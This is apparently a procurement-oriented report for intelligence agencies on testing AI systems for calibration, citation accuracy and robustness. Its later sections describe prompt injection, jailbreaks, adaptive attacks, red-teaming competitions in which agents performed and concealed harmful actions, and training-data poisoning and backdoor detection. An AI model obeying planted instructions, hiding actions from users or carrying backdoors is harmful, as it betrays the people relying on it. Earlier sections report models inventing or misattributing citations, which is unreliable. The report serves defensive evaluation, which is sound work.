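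When an agency may never learn whether a judgement was right, one partial remedy is to score the system's forecasts of related indicators. ICD 203 already directs analysts to name indicators that would change the uncertainty of a judgement, and the agency can often find out later whether those indicators occurred. For example, it can learn whether a government moved field hospitals to the border by 1 March, even if it never learns whether that government intended to invade.

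An agency can test the system on closed cases, provided that the model doesn't already know how they ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) discusses research finding that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome doesn't reliably work. Public history is therefore a poor source of test questions. Agencies have an unusual advantage because they hold old judgements whose outcomes they learned but never published.

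Some checks on a model's probabilities don't require known answers. The probability of an event and that of its opposite should add up to 100%, and a war by June can't be more probable than a war by December. Petridis and colleagues had models turn a number into a word and, in a separate query, turn the word back into a number. Frontier models mostly returned a number close to the original, while a few models did no better than chance. Failing such a check proves that something is wrong, but a model can pass them all and still be badly mistaken about the world. When nobody can score a judgement, the useful part of the output is the explanation of what the judgement rests on, and the reader should know that the percentage has no record of accuracy to support it.

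### A requirement a buyer could write

The figures below are illustrative, and an agency would set its own according to what a wrong answer costs.

1. The system gives each major judgement a probability from 1% to 99% that it is true, with the matching ICD 203 term. It describes the strength of the evidence in a separate sentence.
2. The agency tests the complete system on its own questions. Their answers became known only after the model's training data ended, and the vendor has not seen them.
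3. Calibration error over ten equal bins is at most 0.05. Of the judgements given 95% or more, at least 90% prove true.
4. The Brier score is at least 0.02 better than the score from always giving the overall success rate, and AUROC is at least 0.70.
5. The system answers at least 85% of the questions that qualified analysts can answer from the same material, and declines at least 90% of those that the material can't settle.
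6. When the instructions give one point for a right answer, none for declining and minus three for a wrong answer, the total score is above zero.
7. The system labels a probability as untested if the agency has no scored record for that kind of question.

The model that always answers "71.5%" would pass the limit on calibration error but fail the fourth clause. The 0.02 margin and the 0.70 are both achievable, since Claude models did slightly better than the first on Polymarket questions without any search, and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reached about the second on its conjectures. A calibration error of 0.05 is more ambitious. The best model in Nel's test had 0.120, so a vendor would probably have to correct the model's raw numbers to meet the limit. All four frontier models failed the sixth clause on SimpleQA without the added check.

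## Do its sources support what it says?

Even when a model states how likely its answer is to be correct, readers need a source to check it. Attribution means linking each claim to a source that supports it and that the reader can open. Chatbots with web search often put a link after nearly every sentence, which looks like attribution even when the links don't open or don't support the claims. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, intelligence staff at a US Air Force wing ask how anyone can verify traceability when a model may invent its sources. They add that nobody would trust a human analyst who invented sources.

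### Five things to check

A citation is fully sound only if it passes five checks:

1. The source exists.
2. The reader can open it.
3. It supports the claim.
4. The system drew the answer from it.
5. The source is itself credible.

Suppose an analyst asks where a foreign air-defence brigade is, and the system answers that it moved to a port city in March, with a link to a newspaper article. The article exists, the link opens, and the article says that the brigade moved there in March. But the model took the claim from an anonymous blog post that came up in the same search, and the software added the newspaper link afterwards because the article's wording was the closest match. The newspaper had copied the claim from a website that the brigade's government runs to mislead foreigners. This answer passes the first three checks and fails the last two. A careful reader who follows the link will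 trust the answer more, without good reason. And if the blogger later admits to inventing the story, nobody will know that this answer relied on the post.

Some systems add citations after writing an answer. Wang, Conroy and colleagues, in *Laboratory for Analytic Sciences in TREC 2025 RAG and RAGTIME Tracks*, describe software that compares each sentence of a finished answer with sentences in the documents and cites the most similar ones. They credit it with better citation scores in one of their set-ups. This is a sensible way to give readers something to check, but the citations don't record where the model got its claims.

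A tester can carry out the fourth check by altering a document. If the cited report lists 14 launchers, the tester changes the number to 17 and asks again. An answer that draws on the report should now give 17. If the answer is still 14, the model is relying on another document or on what it learned in training.

The fifth check is whether the source itself is reliable, which depends on facts outside the system. A citation can fail this check even when the source fully supports the claim. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, includes a case from Czech public radio. When asked why Volodymyr Zelensky doesn't wear suits, both ChatGPT and Copilot cited a website that the Czech army's secret service had designated as spreading Russian disinformation.

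Even the third check takes some judgement. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), a US government intelligence analyst, imagines a surveillance report on an espionage suspect who drove through stop lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. A model might summarise this by saying that the suspect drove "evasively". The report supports the account of the driving, but the motive is a judgement that needs its own source, such as a document on what counter-surveillance driving looks like. A reviewer who accepts any citation roughly on the subject will miss this kind of error. McMahon wants the tool to put exact wording in quotation marks and keep facts separate from characterisations.

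### Precision and recall

Two fractions summarise the results of the third check across a whole answer. Citation recall is the share of claims whose citations fully support them. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.

Take a report with ten claims and twelve citations:

| Claims | Citations | Citations that support their claim | Claims fully supported |
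|---|---|---|---|
| 3 claims with one good citation each | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 claims with two good citations each | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 claims with one bad citation each | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 claim with no citation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 10 claims | 12 | 9 | 6 |

Recall is 6/10, or 60%, and precision is 9/12, or 75%. If recall is low, readers get claims that no source supports, and if precision is low, they check documents that don't help.

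A vendor could raise precision to 100% by deleting the three bad citations, although the remaining citations would still support only six of the report's ten claims. Attaching every available document to every claim would raise recall but sharply lower precision. Measuring both prevents these two tricks, but a system that writes one safe sentence with one good link would still score 100% on each. A tester therefore also needs to measure content coverage, the share of the important facts that the answer includes.

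Researchers use these names differently. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, define citation recall as above. Wang and colleagues describe a scoring scheme in which "citation precision" is the share of relevant sentences that have correct citations, or rightly have none, which is closer to what others call recall. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports the share of cited claims that their sources support, which in the worked case would be six out of nine, or 67%. The same report could therefore score 60%, 67% or 75%, so a contract should spell out the fraction, not just name it.

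### How retrieval finds evidence and loses it

Evidence can go missing or change at each step of retrieval-augmented generation.

The software first cuts the documents into passages and builds an index of them. For a 2025 test run by NIST, the US standards agency, organisers cut about 11 million web pages into 113 million ten-sentence passages, each overlapping the next by five sentences. Cutting can separate a claim from whatever qualifies it. If an intelligence report describes its informant as untested on page one and gives the informant's story on page four, a search may well return only the story.

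The software turns each question into one or more search queries and ranks the passages against them. Older methods match keywords. Newer ones also match related words, so a search for "tank" can find "armoured vehicle". Wang and colleagues measured what share of the relevant passages appeared among the top 100 results, using 301 questions from the 2024 tests. Keyword search found 12%, a newer method called SPLADE found 29%, and their best combination found 32%. Because the passages overlap and pages repeat one another, missing two-thirds of the passages doesn't mean missing two-thirds of the facts. But a model can't weigh contrary evidence it never received, and citation precision and recall won't detect the gap, because they only score the claims in the answer.

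The software then sets how much text the model sees. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* tested a small research agent and found that raising the limit from 400 to 1,500 characters per source increased the share of cited claims that their sources supported from 45% to 58%. When the researchers supplied the correct sources themselves, the same change increased the share from 37% to 58%, so the amount of text mattered more than whether the source was the right one. Larger models may behave differently, but this setting is easy to change, and a buyer should ask about it.

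Finally, the model writes the answer and attaches the citations. It can merge two reports into one event, drop a "not", or fill a gap from its training data and cite the nearest passage.

"Deep research" products repeat these steps many times and combine the results in a long cited report. They usually divide the work among several agents, so a fact may be rewritten three or four times before it reaches the reader. Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from each agent in three leading open-source systems, using 20 research questions. They compared each sentence with the material that agent had received, so they could see where an error began.

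Agents that summarised one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, in between 0.9% and 14.9% of sentences, depending on the system. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62% of sentences, and the one that turned these summaries into research notes did so in 71%. Mistakes here include lost citations as well as invented facts. The automated judge that scored the sentences matched human labels exactly on only 76% of a 50-sentence sample. The individual figures are therefore rough, but the judge's errors are unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between 0.9% and 62%.

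The team also traced errors in AI-Q's final reports and found that the agent that assembles the report introduced 84.7% of them. About 31% of that agent's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source the claim depended on. This is fairly good news for buyers, since losing track of a source should be easier to fix than making things up. Two simple changes raised citation recall by 5 percentage points and precision by 3 to 7: telling the assembling agent not to use uncited material and giving it raw excerpts instead of rewritten notes.

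### Keeping answers current

Retrieval is also the main way to keep answers current, which Adam C and Carter called a fundamental requirement for intelligence work. Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models* summarises a paper by Air Force captain Jonathan Nicholson that recommends retrieval for combat because retraining a model is slow and expensive.

But adding a new document doesn't remove the old one. A collection may hold last month's order of battle alongside this morning's, and a search that ranks by similarity of wording won't necessarily put the later one first. The model may also repeat what it learned in training even when a retrieved passage contradicts it. In the EBU study, 47% of answers about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the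 2026 World Cup. In the study's press release, EBU (2025) reports that major accuracy problems, including outdated information, affected 20% of all answers.

Search may also make models less likely to decline questions they can't answer. The EBU report cites research by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard found that chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had gained live web search. A model can write a response from search results even when they don't contain the answer.

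### How often citations fail

The easiest thing to measure is whether a link exists and opens. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten models and research agents made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Between 5% and 18% of the links didn't open. Between 3% and 13% of the links also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and the researchers count these as invented. A few may be real pages that the archive never saved.

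On average, the two research agents invented links more often than the simpler search assistants did (10.7% against 4.8%), but Google's agent had a much higher rate (13.3%) than OpenAI's (3.5%). Most of OpenAI's dead links were real pages that had gone offline.

This problem is easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool that tests each link and looks for an archived copy, and let them correct their answers. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. Checking citations is even easier on a closed network, because the software can look up every cited document in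 the agency's own collection before it displays the answer.

Support is a much bigger problem. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write cited reports on 130 research questions, then fetched each cited page. A second model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific claim. Results for five of the models were:

| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
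|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |

A reader who clicks a few links in these reports and glances at the headlines will find almost nothing wrong. Newer models didn't reliably do better than older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 on source support (58.7% against 51.8%), but Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

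More searching seemed to make models' claims less well supported. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (mostly searches and page visits) from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the sources supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have too many passages to combine.

These figures may be somewhat too harsh. When several sentences came before a single link, the software assumed that the link supported all of them, although the model may have cited it only for the last. The judge also failed any claim when it was unsure whether the source supported it. If models cite less often per sentence in longer reports, the first rule could explain part of the fall. It is unlikely to explain a drop from 79% to 17%, and a reader would be just as unsure which sentences the link covered.

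The EBU study is older but used human raters. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common news questions and rated 2,709 answers. They found a significant problem in 45% of answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18%. The sourcing figures include answers that gave no sources, so they aren't comparable with the percentages from Onweller and colleagues.

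Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, described "ceremonial citations" that give an impression of research but don't support the claims. Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the Gulf of America, including one on first-class train seats and one on a mumps outbreak. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in those quotations, and some of the quotations appeared to be invented. Misquotation should particularly worry an intelligence agency, because readers tend to assume that quotations are exact.

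A public multilingual test from NIST comes close to intelligence work. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), thirteen teams built systems that write English reports from a collection of four million news articles, split equally among Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Assessors focused on whether a citation supported each claim. They also listed the questions that a good report should answer, and a report got credit for an answer only if it cited a supporting document. If a report said that the collection had no information on a point, its score rose if this was true and fell if it wasn't.

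The Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, which works on tools for intelligence analysts, entered this test and a related one in English. In the English test, it matched the top score for coverage on 10 of the 20 topics assessors had evaluated, but Wang and colleagues call its citation accuracy "middling". A team can be good at finding facts but mediocre at citing their sources, so an acceptance test should score the two separately.

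### What intelligence sourcing rules add

US agencies already have rules for citing sources, set out in ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 206 (ICD 206), *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. It requires a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a specific judgement depends on one. The endnote states who produced the information and when, identifies the document precisely enough for a reader to retrieve it, and gives the classification of both the document and the information taken from it. Background reading goes in a separate list, so analysts can't pad the endnotes with sources their analysis doesn't rely on.

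The directive also requires source descriptors, which briefly assess the quality of a source. A descriptor may cover whether the source was in a position to know, what motives or biases it has, whether anyone has validated it, and whether an adversary might be using it to deceive. If the information is much older than the document, as when a report published today describes a photograph taken in March, the descriptor should include that fact. For intelligence and diplomatic reports, the analyst must take the descriptor from the original and must flag and explain any substantial change. Models tend to reword text, and shortening "has provided some reliable reporting" to "reliable" would be a substantial change. Software should therefore copy the descriptor word for word and keep it attached to every passage from that document.

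RAND's *Data Provenance* describes a different kind of help. Software can score documents for trustworthiness and let only vetted ones into retrieval, which also makes it harder for an attacker to plant a document. This works well for regulations and manuals but less well for intelligence, where a report from a dubious informant may be the only one there is, and an analyst needs to see it with a warning attached.

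A Virginia Tech project, *Trusting Sources and Machines* (2026), is exploring how a retrieval system could show both the reliability of its documents and the model's confidence in its synthesis. The project starts from the premise that current systems often can't assess or communicate this uncertainty rigorously. Showing the two separately would help analysts decide what to check. An analyst should read the original cable if the model has probably misread it, but needs another source if the model has accurately summarised a bad informant. With only a single figure of 60%, the analyst wouldn't know which to do. A related project, *Addressing uncertainty in LLM outputs for trust calibration* (2025), worked on visual conventions and interface designs for showing uncertainty in a model's summaries.

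The second check is harder when the reader isn't allowed to open the source. ICD 206 lets an agency leave details out of an endnote to keep its classification down, as long as someone with the right access can still find the source. If a retrieval system searches documents that the user isn't cleared to read, its answer may leak their contents, and the user can't verify the citation. The system should search only documents that the user may open.

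ICD 206 also calls for the "most original source", and strongly encourages a summary statement that identifies which sources really corroborate one another. Several reports often trace back to one origin, and counting them as separate evidence can badly distort a judgement. Suppose an analyst initially gives a troop movement a 50% chance of having happened, and thinks a report of it is three times as likely to appear if it happened as if it didn't. One report raises the probability to 75%, which is "likely" on the ICD 203 scale. Three independent reports raise it to 96% (odds of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1), which is "almost certain". If all three reports repeat the same informant's account, the probability should stay at about 75%.

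Retrieval makes this mistake easy to make, because texts copied from one another have similar wording and tend to appear together in the results. Tracing a claim back to its source can be slow. In an answer about Elon Musk, Gemini attributed a claim to Wikipedia without a link. The Wikipedia page attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a Le Monde article, which was behind a paywall.

Web pages also change after someone cites them. ICD 206 requires agencies to preserve a record of changeable sources for at least a year, so a system that searches the web would need to save each page as the model received it. A supplementary standard, ICS 206-01, applies to public and commercial information. According to Pangea Research, the 2024 version covers how analysts should document their use of an AI tool and handle data repackaged by a commercial provider, which ICD 203 and ICD 206 don't. ODNI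 also publishes a technical specification for recording source citations as structured data, so a buyer can ask for citations in that format.

### A requirement for sourced answers

The thresholds below would suit analytic work, and an agency could relax them for a tool that searches the agency's travel rules. The 90% recall threshold is well above the best result from Onweller and colleagues, so a vendor would probably have to add a step that compares each claim with its cited passage and removes claims the passage doesn't support. That step will also remove some true and useful claims, so the requirement also sets a minimum for coverage.

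1. Before showing an answer, the software confirms that every cited document exists and that this user may open it. A test of 1,000 citations finds no failures.
2. Reviewers read the cited passages for at least 300 claims from the agency's own questions. Citations fully support at least 90% of all claims that need one, including claims with no citation, and at least 90% of citations support their claim. Every direct quotation matches its source exactly.
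3. Answers contain at least 80% of the facts that analysts listed in advance as essential, including evidence against the main conclusion. When the collection holds nothing on a question, the system says so in at least 90% of cases.
4. The system cites only passages that the model received. When testers change a detail in a cited document, the answer changes to match in at least 95% of cases.
5. Each citation gives the originator, the dates of the document and of the information, the classification, and the source descriptor, copied word for word from the original where there is one.
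6. In test sets where the agency knows which reports share an origin, the system presents at least 90% of them as a single source.
7. Within an hour of someone loading a document that replaces an older one, answers use the new document in at least 95% of test cases.

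## Does it hold up when someone tries to mislead it?

Robustness is how well a system keeps working as intended when someone tries to make it fail. A system can cite its sources accurately and still mislead its readers if an opponent wrote one of those sources. An opponent who finds a document that the model misreads can also send similar ones every day.

An intelligence agency has to read captured documents, intercepted emails and foreign propaganda, so it can't tell its staff not to open suspicious files, as a company can. It will want a model to read this material too, because there is far too much for people to get through.

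### Why a model can't keep instructions and data apart

Prompt injection means planting text that redirects a model. It is indirect when the attacker doesn't access the system directly but writes something the system later reads, such as an email or a web page. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. If a CV contains an instruction to approve the candidate, the model may follow it.

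Databases have a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form can run as a command. Programmers prevent it by passing the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved documents as one sequence of text, with no separate channel for instructions, and predicts what comes next from all of it. Developers can mark where a document begins and ends, and train the model to give priority to instructions outside the marks. But the marks are also text, and training only makes the model likely to respect them. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use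 for a language model.

### What an opponent can reach

The danger depends on which part of the system an opponent can get at:

| What the opponent reaches | Possible harm | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| The user's prompt, through an insider or a stolen account | The system reveals reports that this person has no need to see, or gives help it should refuse | Search limited to what the user may open; training to refuse; logs |
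| A document the system reads | A summary omits a warning, or an agent emails files to an outsider | No access to secrets or powerful tools while the system reads outside text; human approval of outgoing messages |
| The public web | Planted articles make a false troop movement look well reported | Vetted sources; counting reports by origin |
| The training data | The model works normally until a chosen phrase appears, then describes a real threat as harmless | Filtering the data; further training on clean data; scans for hidden behaviour |
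| The supplier | An altered model affects every system built on it | Checks on the model's origin; the agency's own tests; limits on what the system can do |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety rules. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For some models, the time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, according to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025). Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

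Seven hours is enough to deter a casual troublemaker, but it's less than one working day for a foreign intelligence service. Access limits therefore protect an agency's secrets better than refusals do. If the software searches only the files a user may open, a jailbreak won't reveal anything the user couldn't already read.

An opponent may be able to mislead a model just by publishing a few plausible false articles on the web, without injecting any instructions. This attack works on human analysts too, but they may notice that a newspaper has no history or that five articles share the same odd phrase, whereas retrieval tends to return such articles together.

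Suppliers can also create risk unintentionally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to trick than leading US models into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* refers to these earlier tests. But a supplier's nationality is a poor guide to robustness, since the model with the highest attack success rate in the competition itself came from Google.

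### Why the number of tries matters

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attacker gets the behaviour sought, under stated conditions. The number of tries is one of those conditions. If each try has an independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. An opponent can send 100 emails for almost nothing. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In the table below, 0.5% and 8.5% are the attack success rates for the most and least resistant of those models.

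| Success rate per try | At least one success in 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Repeated attempts at an attack aren't fully independent. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes five attacks that succeeded 57% of the time on average when testers tried each once. After 25 tries at each, the average was 80%. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have worked. The attacks must therefore have differed widely, with some working almost every time and others hardly ever. A single average doesn't show this, so CAISI recommends also reporting the rate for each harmful task. Separate rates are also useful because an agent that sends a harmless email to a stranger does much less damage than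 one that runs a malicious program.

The formula can also understate the danger, because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failed tries. A buyer should treat it as a warning that a small chance of success per try can become a large one over many tries, and should directly measure how often attackers succeed within 10 and 100 tries.

The success rate also depends on what counts as a try. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants could experiment freely and then submit their best attempts for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all 271,588 attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The study uses the lower figure, but a vendor could honestly quote either one.

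A test in which no attack succeeds can also be misleading. If attacks succeed 1% of the time, there is still about a 5% chance that 300 independent attempts will all fail. Keeping the risk of any success over 100 attempts to about 5% would require a success rate of no more than about 0.05%. To show with about 95% confidence that the rate is below that, testers would need some 6,000 attempts with no successes. Few agencies will run that many tests for every harmful action.

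### Old attacks make an easy test

Developers can study published attacks and train a model to resist them. If those attacks then rarely succeed, the model may only have learned to handle familiar examples. A real opponent can keep changing the attack until something works.

CAISI measured how much more often attacks succeed when they are developed for a specific model. It used AgentDojo, a public test in which an agent does office work in a simulated workspace, travel service, bank and messaging system while some of the material it reads contains instructions meant to redirect it. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which was among the most resistant at the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and AISI then used some of the workspace tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tried them on other tasks they had held back. The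 strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so the attackers didn't need to know exactly what the agent would be doing.

The model is old, so the 81% is weak evidence about current products, but the problem with the test remains. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger, adaptive attacks also got past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some of those defences originally had a reported attack success rate of 0%, according to Dziemian and colleagues. When a vendor claims that its product blocks 99% of attacks, a buyer should ask who chose the attacks and whether those people could try again after seeing the defence.

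### What the large competitions found

Public competitions are one way to find attackers who adapt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. On average, 5.7% of attacks through the user's prompt succeeded, compared with 27.1% of attacks through outside material. When the goal was a prohibited action rather than prohibited text or a leak, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. The documents an agent reads therefore deserve more attention than its users.

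The researchers also built a test set of selected attacks that had already succeeded. Within ten tries per scenario, the success rate approached 100% for most models, including some that were not in the competition. This result shows what a well-prepared opponent could do, but it doesn't measure how often a typical attempt would succeed.

The 2026 competition was harder because participants had to make an agent do something harmful and also hide this from the user. Gray Swan, a security company, ran it with support from AISI and several AI developers, some of whose models were targets. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary. Software checked whether the agent had done the harmful thing, and a language model usually judged whether the agent's reply revealed the attack.

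All 13 models failed at least sometimes. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, but attackers still succeeded against it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%, and failed in all 37.

These rates count only attacks that stayed hidden. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took it in 1–3%. These overall rates are better for judging damage, because sending an agency's files to a foreign server does harm whether or not the model's reply mentions it. The hidden-attack rates measure how often a user would have no clue that anything had happened.

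More capable models weren't reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a difficult science test and its attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. Davies found a similarly weak link for jailbreaks. Within the Claude family, however, attacks succeeded less often against larger models, with rates of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku. An agency that wants a small model for a laptop or an isolated network may therefore get one that is easier to mislead.

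The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Only 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 53% on the open-weight Qwen3 VL. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, but none that had succeeded against Qwen worked on Opus. Testers will therefore learn very little about a strong model from attacks collected on weak ones. Newer models may do better. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, failed on 16% of these attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

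Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants saw the conversation before they wrote their attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. Most real attackers know less. But the participants were competing for a share of $40,000 over a few weeks, and couldn't adapt their attack partway through the agent's task. A foreign service could spend much more time and money, and might learn about the system from an insider, so an agency's own risk could be higher than these rates.

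Public evidence from military settings is much thinner. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, says in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". Its SABER programme is building a team that attacks AI on drones and ground vehicles in field exercises. But the programme excludes language models and doesn't develop defences, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). On the civilian side, CAISI was still asking companies in January 2026 how they measure the security of agents, MeriTalk reported.

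### How few planted documents can poison a model

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data, or in a collection it searches, so that the model learns or repeats what the attacker wants. In a searched collection, one document can be enough if it ranks highly for the right question. Training data seemed safer because there is so much of it. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text.

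*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of training data that was poisoned hardly affected whether an attack worked. The team, from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data, meant to make the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

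Planting 100 documents in the training text didn't work, but planting 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack had required 0.1% of that text, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

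Attackers could realistically plant poisoned text on the web. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one widely used training collection. An agency that trains a model further on its own examples also can't rely on clean examples to dilute poisoned ones. When the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even as the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

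The study's main lesson is that a huge training collection gives much less protection than people assumed. It doesn't show that anyone could sabotage a finished commercial model with 250 web pages. The researchers tested simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish and switching from English to German. Making a model play down reports about one missile brigade might take many more documents. In one experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

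An ordinary acceptance test would probably miss a backdoor, because the model behaves normally unless its input contains the trigger. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, gives a military example from image recognition in *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*. A system that distinguishes soldiers from civilians could have a backdoor that makes it treat anyone wearing a certain patch as a civilian. IARPA spent several years looking for ways to find such backdoors in finished models, as a buyer would need to do.

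*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches to detecting trojans. One looks for statistical oddities in the model's internal numbers. It is fast but works poorly on large models. The other works backwards to reconstruct the trigger, which is more powerful but needs much more computing. Teams submitted detectors, and government testers ran them on models the teams had not seen.

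In a round on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated clean models from poisoned ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. But every backdoor in that round worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was close to guessing. In another round, on models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors made little difference, with a median drop in AUROC of less than 0.05. Twelve models are too few to settle whether less reliable backdoors are harder to detect. But a spy might accept a backdoor that works half the time, so the perfect scores are only limited evidence that the detectors would catch a real attack.

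Reese and colleagues also found that clean models can develop similar weaknesses by accident, which leads to false alarms. Nobody can yet be certain of removing a backdoor without damaging the rest of the model. The programme didn't cover AI agents or models with more than about 7 billion parameters, so it left out most of what agencies now want to buy. The report recommends combining careful choice of data, checks on a model's origin, filters and continuous monitoring. None of these would guarantee a clean model, so an agency should also limit the harm that a compromised one could do.

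### Train the model or limit the system?

Training a model to resist injection helps. The gap between 0.5% and 8.5% is large, and Dziemian and colleagues think it depends more on a model's family and training than on its general ability. But even the best-trained model sometimes failed.

Making a model harder to mislead also makes it less useful. The simplest lesson to teach it is to ignore instructions inside documents, but military documents are full of instructions. An officer may want an agent to read an operations order and prepare the forms it calls for. A model that treats the order as a possible attack will do nothing, or stop to ask about every line. Blocking suspicious phrases also hinders analysts who study hostile messages and need the system to read them. David C warns that such blocking is also weak protection, since attackers can rephrase a message in endless ways.

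David C compares a model to a deputy whom outsiders can talk into misusing his authority. The worst outcome is the same as if the attacker had direct access to the deputy's tools. He recommends limiting what the system can do with ordinary software rules that apply whatever the model writes. For example, when a model reads text from someone, its permissions should drop to what that person would have. He credits this rule to a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who emails a supply depot isn't allowed to change its orders, so a model reading the email shouldn't be allowed to either.

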